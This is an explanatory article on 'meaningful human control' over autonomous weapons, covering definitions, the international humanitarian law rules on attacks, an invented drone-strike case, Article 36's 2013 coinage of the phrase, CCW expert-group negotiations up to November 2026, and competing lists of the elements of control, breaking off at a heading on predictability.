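# Meaningful human control over weapons and the assumption that operators in control will obey international law

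## Autonomous weapons and the rules an attack must satisfy

Meaningful human control is a proposed requirement that people have enough understanding of an attack, and enough influence over it, for the decision to use force to be theirs. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into use in 2013, and states have debated it since without agreeing on a definition. The debate is mostly about autonomous weapons, which select a target and strike it without anyone approving the strike. Many supporters of the requirement expect a person in control to keep attacks lawful under international humanitarian law (also called the law of war), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Critics answer that this expectation assumes a lot about the person.

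### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Selecting a target means choosing what to strike, such as a particular vehicle or radar, and engaging it means applying force to it. A missile that steers itself towards a tank that a gunner has chosen does not meet this definition, however sophisticated its guidance, because it engages the target without selecting it.

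The United States defines the term in almost the same way in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the current text covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator, including weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

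Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that such a weapon carries a target profile, a set of technical indicators that its sensors and software can recognise. It applies force when something in its surroundings fits that profile, so the surroundings partly trigger the strike. Much of the legal difficulty arises because the user decides earlier, on assumptions about what the circumstances will be when the weapon strikes, and may not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when.

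Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. Many warships carry a radar-guided close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, as a last defence against missiles, and navies have had guns of this kind since the 1970s. The crew sets the criteria and switches the gun to automatic. The gun then detects, tracks and fires by itself, because an incoming missile leaves no time for anyone to approve each burst. The version of Directive 3000.09 that the Department of Defense replaced in 2023 allowed supervised autonomous weapons like these to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select human beings as targets.

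A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, targets radar transmitters. Radars give off a distinctive signal, so the Harpy can recognise them without machine learning. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, the manufacturer calls the Harpy fully autonomous, and its buyers include Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

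A remotely piloted drone, by contrast, is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Its crew may sit thousands of kilometres away, but they watch the video, choose the target and release the missile. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, likewise says in its guide to the debate that such a drone may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to a human operator. Even if the aircraft holds its own course and image-recognition software draws boxes around vehicles on the crew's screen, the weapon is not autonomous, because a person still selects the target. Software that only recommends targets is a decision support system, which can greatly affect an operator's judgement without making the weapon autonomous.

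Some weapons fall between these cases. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The article concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether people choose to let it act alone.

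The Group of Governmental Experts, the body of state delegates that works on these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, takes the opposite approach. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, and the September 2026 version keeps those verbs. In an automatic United Nations transcript of that month's session, the Chair explains that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. On that reading, an Altius with the full capability would seem to count even if its operator approves every strike.

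The Chair also dealt with weapons that people send against a group of targets. If the personnel have identified the group, such as a particular formation of tanks, they have selected the targets. If they have only named a category, such as tanks in general, and the machine decides which objects within it to strike, the weapon still fits the description. This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. *Just Security* gives the example of a swarm of drones launched at a formation that scatters before they arrive, and asks whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. By then, the operator's choice covers less than it did at launch.

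### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature classifies weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of decisions from finding a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, as with the piloted drone, the weapon strikes only what a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The ship's gun fits this category as long as someone supervises it. With a human out of the loop, as with the Harpy, no person takes part after activation. The Pentagon's categories are roughly similar, and the Congressional Research Service observes that they depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is.

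These labels describe a person's position in a sequence, but not what that person knows, how long they have, or whether they could realistically decide otherwise. Two operators could both be "in the loop" under very different conditions. One might have watched a building for six hours, be able to telephone an analyst, and be free to decline to fire without giving reasons. The other might receive forty proposed targets an hour, each with a map reference and a confidence score, and press a key for each.

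The same goes for the other two positions. A sailor supervising a close-in gun can override it, but when a missile is seconds away, the override is of little use unless he already knows that something is wrong. An officer who sends a radar-hunting munition over empty desert, where the enemy has only one radar, is out of the loop after launch, but she may still be surer of what the weapon will hit than the man with forty targets an hour.

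Governments nevertheless describe their policies in this vocabulary. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the unpublished text describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither phrase specifies how long the human has to think.

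### The rules on attack

The relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined it. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes, rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist in customary law. Customary law binds states without a treaty, but a particular wording of a rule may not fully reflect it. At the September 2026 session, Türkiye stated for the record that it accepted the expert group's text without conceding that the wording reflects settled custom.

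Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This is wider than ordinary usage, because it counts troops who shell an advancing column from their own trenches as attacking it. Autonomous weapons make it harder to tell what counts as one attack. The article does not specify whether the user of a munition that loiters for an hour and strikes three vehicles has made one attack or three, and the answer affects how often somebody has to apply the rules. Boulanin and colleagues list among the open questions how far in advance, and from how far away, the required evaluations may be made.

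Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military targets. Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge can therefore become a military objective and later stop being one. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such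 as a house or a school, the attacker must presume that it is still civilian.

If the target passes that test, the attack must also be proportionate. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that proportionality depends on what the attacker could foresee, so the number of deaths alone does not determine whether an attack was proportionate. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the treaty provides no formula for comparing them, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

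Article 57 requires attackers to take practical precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited research centre, adds that the required care generally rises with the risk to civilians. The word "feasible" leaves room for judgement and for honest mistakes, which are not always breaches. In a study of these provisions, Queguiner says the wording is flexible because mistakes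 and misjudgements are inevitable, but he insists that the rules are still clear standards of conduct.

Article 48 places its duty on the parties to the conflict. Under Article 57, the duties to verify, to choose means carefully and to refrain from excessive attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which will often mean a commander and staff more than the operator at the console. The article does not specify who must cancel an attack, but the NATO centre's guide treats those who carry out an attack as also bound by the precautions. On any of these readings, the duties fall on states and people, not on the weapon.

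Boulanin and colleagues explain that states and experts disagree about whether the law requires a person to make each judgement personally. Some hold that the law regulates effects, so armed forces may combine people and machines as they like provided the results are lawful. Others hold that it also requires human beings to do the evaluating. The articles give some support to both views, since they describe outcomes to avoid as well as people who verify, expect and decide. Boulanin and colleagues find no general answer in existing law on how much human involvement compliance requires.

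### An attack on a suspected supply truck

An invented case shows what the rules involve in practice. A surveillance drone films a canvas-covered truck leaving a depot that enemy forces use. An informant has said that shells for an artillery battery travel along the road the truck is on. The truck is a common civilian model, and in about ten minutes it will reach a village where it is market day. An officer has a remotely piloted drone, armed with a missile, within range of the truck.

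Under the rule of distinction, she has to establish whether this truck is a military objective now. Because it is a civilian model, that depends on its use rather than its appearance. She needs to know what it carries, where it is going, how reliable the informant is, and whether the depot also sends out flour. She should also find out what she can about the driver. If he is a civilian taking no direct part in hostilities, she has to include his likely death in the next assessment.

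To judge proportionality, she must compare the harm she expects with the advantage she anticipates. The harm depends on who will be near the truck at impact, the missile's blast radius, and whether a load of shells would explode and destroy the nearest houses. Cameras and weapons data can supply much of this information. The advantage depends on what the shells are for. Stopping one truck may matter a lot if the battery is about to fire on her own side's river crossing, but it matters little if the battery already has a month's supply of shells. Sensors pointed at the truck can't show which is true. That information is in intelligence reports and the operational plan, and the officer has it only if someone has told her.

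She must also take precautions, which means considering whether another drone could look under the canvas from a lower angle, whether a smaller warhead is available, and whether she could strike on a stretch of open road before the village. To decide, she needs to know what resources are available and how many minutes she has left. Article 57 does not require a warning when circumstances do not permit one, and here a warning would probably let the shells escape. During the attack, the wind lifts the canvas and she sees sacks of grain. She must now call off the attack, which requires a live picture, a working link and a weapon that someone can still divert.

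Suppose instead that she had launched a loitering munition forty minutes earlier, with orders to strike covered trucks on that road. The same rules apply, but she has to apply them in advance to a class of trucks she has not seen and to the village as it might look later. She could make this easier by limiting the weapon to the open stretch of road and to half an hour. But if it has no communications link, she could not call off the strike even if the sacks of grain came into view.

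The choice of weapon therefore affects what the officer can know and when she can still act, but it does not determine what she will do. Even with the piloted drone, a clear picture and time to spare, she might misread the cargo in good faith, or see that it is grain and fire anyway. What control must a person have over an attack for the decision to use force to be theirs? Does having that control lead to lawful attacks?

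## Where the phrase came from and what states have done with it

### A minister's promise and a doctrine note

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy that the organisation Article 36 published in April 2013. The organisation, named after the article of Additional Protocol I under which states review whether new weapons are lawful, had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots a year earlier. The paper centres on a mismatch between two official statements. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had taken a more permissive line in a doctrine note on unmanned systems.

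In the note, the ministry described an unmanned aircraft that watches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry saw no legal difference between this and an attack by a crewed aircraft. It wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking anyone, would be "only a small technical step". The ministry considered this "entirely legal", provided someone could show that the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles, including distinction and proportionality, and that the attack satisfied the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when its members may fire).

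The ministry thought that testing the software would be slow and extremely expensive, and that distinction and proportionality would be especially hard for a machine because they often call for sophisticated judgement. Even so, it believed that AI of the necessary standard would probably be available in "less than 15 years", or by about 2026. It considered some autonomous operation "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to tell apart and there was little else around.

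Article 36 objected that the ministry was treating the law as a technical problem with a solution. The organisation argued that proportionality requires the commander to make a moral judgement each time, and that the law develops as people argue over those judgements. It acknowledged in a footnote that people can also choose to violate the rules.

The ministry's note was about what the law would permit, and the minister was promising that Britain would do less, so the two did not strictly contradict each other. But a later government could withdraw that promise without breaking any law, and the promise was also very loose. Somebody always decides to launch an autonomous weapon and sets some limits on its mission, so a minister could claim that its operation was under human control even if nobody knew what it would hit. Article 36 could not envisage a fully autonomous weapon for which no person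 set any parameters, but it held that setting them "is clearly not sufficient human control". The word "meaningful" was there to rule out this minimal reading.

Article 36 asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, to say in detail what that involved, and to support a treaty. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, had already told Parliament in March 2013 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that Britain had no plans to call for a ban. Article 36 replied that if Britain thought existing law already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, it should say so and back an instrument that made this explicit, and that a new rule was needed all the more if Britain thought the law allowed them. The organisation conceded that existing rules did not explicitly prohibit such weapons or require meaningful human control over every attack.

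### Control over what?

Article 36 said that meaningful control would require, among other things, adequate information, a positive action by the operator and accountability for the outcome. It also insisted that the control had to apply to individual attacks. It accepted that one attack might include several target objects, but said control would stop being meaningful once a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects.

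This matters because the law required the officer watching the supply truck to compare the harm and the advantage she expected from striking that truck, on that road, at that time. If she sends a loitering munition to hunt trucks for half an hour on an empty stretch of road, she can think through nearly everything it might do. If it circles for a day over several villages, each strike raises questions she has not considered. In both cases she may still have control over the weapon system, since she launched it, it works as designed, and perhaps she can recall it. Only a requirement of control over individual attacks clearly separates the two missions.

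Even that requirement has a weak point, because the law does not define where one attack ends and another begins. A force that wants to fly long autonomous missions could describe each mission as a single attack. Article 36's test of whether the strikes need separate consideration is a sensible response, but someone must still judge how different the strikes are.

In May 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Many states welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others said that it needed more work. Most people who took up the phrase dropped the words "over individual attacks". Later in 2014, UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, observed in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that the phrase was "entering currency without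 this modifier". Some people might take it to mean control over weapon systems, and others control over their critical functions, which the ICRC described as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

The word "control" was just as open to interpretation. UNIDIR noted that some would take it to mean that an operator monitors the weapon and makes every critical decision, especially the decision to attack a given target. Others would argue that designers can provide enough control by building a weapon that functions reliably and predictably, even if no person approves each attack. On that second view, a sufficiently reliable and predictable autonomous weapon is under meaningful human control as soon as it is built. A campaigner who wants to ban such weapons and an engineer who builds them could therefore both support the phrase.

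UNIDIR regarded this looseness as partly a strength because governments and the public could discuss human control without knowing much about the technology or predicting how it would develop. UNIDIR also suggested that the phrase might never need a precise definition, since humanitarian law uses terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them. The comparison is a little generous, because states have long applied "unnecessary suffering" under binding treaties, while meaningful human control had no treaty or body of practice behind it.

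A precise definition would have forced states to make awkward choices. UNIDIR cites Paul Scharre, an American specialist in military autonomy, who pointed out that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would have failed one set of minimum standards for meaningful control proposed at the May meeting. A strict definition could therefore outlaw weapons that states already relied on, such as the automatic guns that defend ships, while a lax one would hardly exclude anything.

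That helps to explain the range of its supporters. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigning groups, wants a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. According to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, Chinese delegates consistently say that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to meet the standards of humanitarian law. States and campaigners had agreed on the phrase but put off the argument about which weapons it would forbid.

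### The American preference for judgment

The United States had chosen different wording before Article 36 published its paper. The November 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this standard when it revised the directive in 2023. The policy may soon change again. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, which the Pentagon had not released by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the Indian news agency IANS's summary of Washington Post reporting.

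The word "appropriate" in the standard allows the level of judgment to vary with the weapon and the situation. The weapon must be designed to allow for judgment, but the quoted words do not require anyone to exercise it in a given attack. Because the standard covers commanders as well as operators, the relevant judgment could be a commander's decision to deploy the weapon, made long before it selects a target. A person can also form a judgment about an attack without being able to change it, and UNIDIR called judgment a "more passive" idea than control.

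The American side defends its choice by arguing that a person can have control without using any judgment. An operator might receive forty proposed targets an hour and press a key to approve each one. Nothing fires unless he presses the key, and he could refuse any of the strikes, but if he approves them all by reflex, he contributes almost nothing to the decision. On this argument, we care about the thinking behind the use of force, and an operator who isn't thinking could still satisfy a rule that requires control.

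This is a good objection to Lord Astor's promise and to any rule that merely requires a human in the loop. It is weaker against Article 36's proposal. Article 36 wanted the operator to know why the system had suggested an object as a target and what the weapon's effects would be, and it is hard to take in that information forty times an hour. But the objection still partly applies, because an operator with all the information and plenty of time could press the key by reflex.

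The American standard does not deal with this operator either. The design of his weapon and screen satisfies the directive if it allows him to exercise judgment, whether or not he does. Both standards give a person the opportunity to decide well, but neither can ensure that the person takes it.

In the opposite case, someone exercises judgment without having control. Suppose a commander spends all morning studying an area and then launches a munition that nobody can recall. She has exercised judgment over the use of force, and the Pentagon could find the level appropriate. Under a requirement of control over individual attacks, her compliance would depend on whether her morning's work covered each strike the munition went on to make. If it struck something she had never considered, her judgment did not extend to that strike. The example of the reflexive operator shows that control needs to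 be combined with judgment, but it is not a reason to drop control. Most of the drafts that states later worked on included both.

### The wording in Geneva

The CCW parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles did not include the phrase "meaningful human control", and a state could accept responsibility for whatever its weapons did without accepting any particular amount of control over them.

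In 2023 the parties gave the group the more ambitious task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks state positions. This meant the group would write the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted the rolling text and revised it as the talks went on.

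Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists human control and judgement among the subjects of the November 2024 version. By 2025 the expression had become "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but "context-appropriate" soon proved unclear, as "meaningful" had. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, says the Chair asked delegations whether the term allowed people to sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. If it did, it would cover the commander who studies an area all morning as well as the operator who approves each strike.

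The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations remained sharply divided at the March 2026 session. Several states pressed for binding language on context-appropriate judgment and control. The American delegation reportedly opposed the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations rejected as too weak.

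Paragraph 36 of the draft report that the Chair circulated in July dealt with human judgement and control. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the paragraph for its four subparagraphs of practical guidance and urged states to keep that detail. During the negotiations the wording changed from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly describes the control. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate said that her country preferred the earlier wording but could support the new one, because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Neither phrase includes the word "meaningful". During the final session, campaigners held a side event whose title, as listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

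### The report of September 2026

The group's talks ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is officially dated the 4th because the Chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for keeping a deadline open. All the states taking part in the consensus accepted a requirement of control and human judgment. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the Chair said the purpose of this requirement was "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He added that the text also specifies how people are to exercise this control and judgment.

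By then, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes to the draft that removed ethical considerations, any mention of design and development, and references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The Washington Post, as relayed by IANS, reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the last day, and that they also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack.

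These accounts come from a campaigning organisation and from a newspaper that relied partly on unnamed participants. But the United Nations transcript records Austria complaining, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The deletions are therefore fairly well attested, but there is less evidence of who demanded each one.

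The provisions lost from the drafts matter to human control. The ICRC had called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". An officer who launches a weapon without a good idea of how it will behave can hardly be said to decide what it strikes. The Chair told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances, which preserves part of those requirements. The lost provision on reviewing targets is harder to replace. Of everything reported about the drafts, it came closest to what Article 36 had asked for in 2013, because a person would have had to make a decision after the machine selected a target and before the attack.

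States also disagree about how to read the text that remains. According to the United Nations transcript of the final session, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. If those functions include firing at targets, Türkiye would be accepting as enough that a person sets the parameters and the machine does the rest, which Article 36 had dismissed as clearly insufficient.

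It isn't certain what people are supposed to control. Paragraph 25 describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which tied them more closely to the weapon. The Chair maintained that the new wording means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors and weapons, one device may spot a target, another confirm it and a third fire, and these roles can change from moment to moment. Nobody could then say in advance which combination makes up the weapon system. A person might have complete control of the launcher but no influence over the distant sensor that determines what it fires at.

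### A majority for a treaty and a consensus for more talks

Support for binding rules grew quickly during these negotiations. In September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later the number was 76, according to Human Rights Watch, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128). In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to the Anews report on the later conference, 163 states backed that call. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, but the Assembly can adopt them by vote, whereas a single objection can block a decision under the CCW.

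The parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach and the proposal failed, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a summary of Reuters reporting by the Afghan agency Khaama Press.

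Early on Saturday the 21st, the conference settled for giving the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. According to Anews, the group is to advise in 2028 on the instrument's legal status, which could be a binding protocol to the convention. The Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

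Russia led the opposition, according to *Roboți ucigași sunt deja aici*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's account of reporting by the Guardian. Diplomats accused it of deliberate obstruction. Russia had argued at the preparatory meeting in September that existing humanitarian law applies fully and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that war causes. In the United Nations transcript, however, its delegate calls human control an important element that ensures compliance with humanitarian law, then says that each state should decide what form that control takes. A government that opposes a treaty can thus accept the principle of human control while avoiding any outside check on what it means in practice.

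The United States also favours national guidelines over binding international rules. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, it sought flexibility in September even in a non-binding text, including on human judgment. It seems to have been more cooperative than Russia in November. Diplomats in Antena 3's account credited the American delegation with seeking a statement everyone could accept. The delegation also told the conference that Trump and Xi Jinping had that week discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons.

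Other governments' positions are less clear. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states, as well as China and Iran, expressed support for a new protocol or were open to one. But it also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim for the European countries. Britain's remarks in September fit the second claim better, since it welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate with broad support but didn't call for a treaty.

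The states that want a treaty argue that more discussion will not resolve the remaining disagreements. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another "deliberative mandate" would bring no progress, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. If the CCW fails again in 2028, these states could turn to the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots has named as an alternative. They could probably get a treaty there, but perhaps without the countries that have the most advanced weapons.

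The ICRC wants a treaty to require more than human control. In a paper of August 2026, it asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of violations, such as attacks on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also wanted to limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in ordinary service by the time a weapon finds it. Under this rule, the officer could not send a loitering munition after supply trucks of a civilian model, however carefully she had set its limits.

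### Whether meaningful human control is law

Meaningful human control is not a rule of international law, and no treaty in force requires it by that name. The report of September 2026 is not binding, the First Committee's resolution is a recommendation, and the instrument that states will draw up by 2028 may not be binding either. Directive 3000.09 is the internal policy of one country's defence department.

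Customary law is a more plausible route, since nearly every government now says that people should keep control over autonomous weapons. But a customary rule requires states to follow a practice because they believe the law demands it, and some have deliberately avoided saying that it does. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. Russia accepts human control but leaves its form to each state, and the United States has resisted the word "control". Such support is weak evidence of a shared legal duty, particularly when these states don't agree on what the duty would be.

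Existing law indirectly requires some human involvement. For instance, an officer can't meet her duty to verify the target if she has no idea what her weapon will hit. UNIDIR similarly wrote in 2014 that humanitarian law "implicitly entails a certain level of human judgment". But on this reasoning, the law requires control only where people could not otherwise meet their duties. If they could meet those duties reliably with very little control over a weapon, this reasoning would not justify requiring more.

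The 2026 report also lists duties of compliance alongside the requirement of control. The previous winter's draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), already had this structure. One paragraph prohibited attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons. Another prohibited states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. A third permitted the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with humanitarian law, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. A separate paragraph after these covered human judgement and control.

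Human Rights Watch says the adopted report keeps restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. The report also provides for legal reviews, in paragraph 37, and for measures on responsibility and accountability. These provisions mostly repeat existing law. Türkiye insisted that the paragraphs using "must" reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations.

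The repetition is still relevant to the critics' charge because, according to the Chair, states required control and human judgment to ensure compliance, which suggests that they expect people in control to make lawful attacks more likely. But they did not treat control as a substitute for compliance. Under the text, an operator who has full control over a weapon and directs it at civilians meets the control requirement but breaks a different rule.

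## The elements of meaningful control

The phrase "meaningful human control" does little to clarify what it takes for an operator to be in control of a weapon. Since 2013, campaigners, scholars and research institutes have tried to break the concept into elements that a lawyer or an officer could check one at a time.

### Four lists

Article 36's first list, in 2013, consisted of information, a positive action and accountability. At the CCW meeting of May 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scholars who want limits on military robots, proposed a stricter list. The commander or operator should be fully aware of the target area, have time to deliberate, and have a means of aborting the attack quickly. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, added requirements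 for the technology itself.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, took a more practical approach. It listed limits that armed forces can place on the weapon and on the environment where they use it, and ways for people to supervise the weapon.

| | Article 36 (2013) | ICRAC (2014) | Roff and Moyes (2016) | Boulanin and colleagues (2020) |
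|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects, and why an object was suggested as a target | Full awareness of the target area, including changes since planning | Accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context | Enough understanding of weapon and environment to be reasonably certain of the effects |
| Technology | Not listed | Not listed | Predictable, reliable and transparent | Limits on targets, area, duration and effects; fail-safe mechanisms |
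| Environment | Covered only as information | Covered only as awareness | Covered only as information | Exclusion zones, barriers and warnings that keep civilians away |
| Action | A positive action to start the attack | Active thought, time to deliberate and a means to abort | Timely action and the potential for timely intervention | Supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate |
| Accountability | For those who assess the information and carry out the attack | Not listed | For individuals and for the organisations behind the system | A purpose of control, not a separate measure |

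ICRAC's list is the hardest to satisfy. An ordinary artillery shell would fail it, because nobody can call a shell back, and few commanders are fully aware of a target area. The 2020 list is the easiest to turn into orders, since a commander can specify a time limit or an exclusion zone. But a force could take every measure on it and still have an officer who doesn't know what her weapon will treat as a target. Boulanin and colleagues therefore add a general requirement that the user be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects in the specific environment and exercise judgement and intent in each attack.

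### Understanding

A user understands an attack if she knows what she wants to achieve and avoid, what the weapon will treat as a target and how it will apply force, and what else is in the area. Other people and machines may supply much of this information, but Article 36 argued in a 2016 background paper that it must come together at some point so that somebody can make an informed judgement. Nobody understands the attack if an intelligence officer knows about a nearby village and a technician knows about the weapon's sensor, but neither tells the person who launches the weapon.

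People disagree about how much of a weapon's technology its user has to understand. Boulanin and colleagues think that she doesn't need deep knowledge of its inner workings if she can predict how it will operate and the foreseeable consequences. But they note that complex systems eventually fail, and that a user with only shallow knowledge may then be unable to work out what is happening. Engineers call this "automation surprise", and it has contributed to many plane crashes.

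Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for ICRAC, set a higher standard. They wanted a weapon to present its data in terms people can understand, and to explain why it is suggesting a course of action or is about to take one. They acknowledged that deep neural networks, which learn from examples rather than following rules people wrote, mostly could not do this. In their view, weapons that depend on such software are incompatible with meaningful control until research on explaining it makes significant progress.

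Suppose a munition recognises rocket launchers in camera images, and identified 98 out of 100 correctly in trials. All the launchers in the trials were under camouflage netting, and the software has learned to look for the netting. An officer who has seen only the results might confidently send the munition over farmland where growers cover their machinery with nets, without knowing that it could mistake the machinery for launchers.

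To avoid this mistake, she needs to know which features trigger the weapon and how the trial conditions differed from hers, but she doesn't need to read the code. The standard of knowing what the weapon will do is therefore reasonable. It is harder to meet than it sounds, though, because it covers conditions that nobody tested. If the software is opaque, even the engineers may not know how the netting affects the weapon.

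Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper on legal reviews of new weapons, has a practical version of this test. Reviewers should ask which military objects fall within the weapon's target profile and which other objects, including people, might do so.

A user needs to know about the target area as well as the weapon, even when the technology is simple. She can easily learn how the radar-hunting Harpy works, but if she doesn't know that the enemy has put a radar on the roof of a hospital, she can't predict what the attack will do.

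### Predictability

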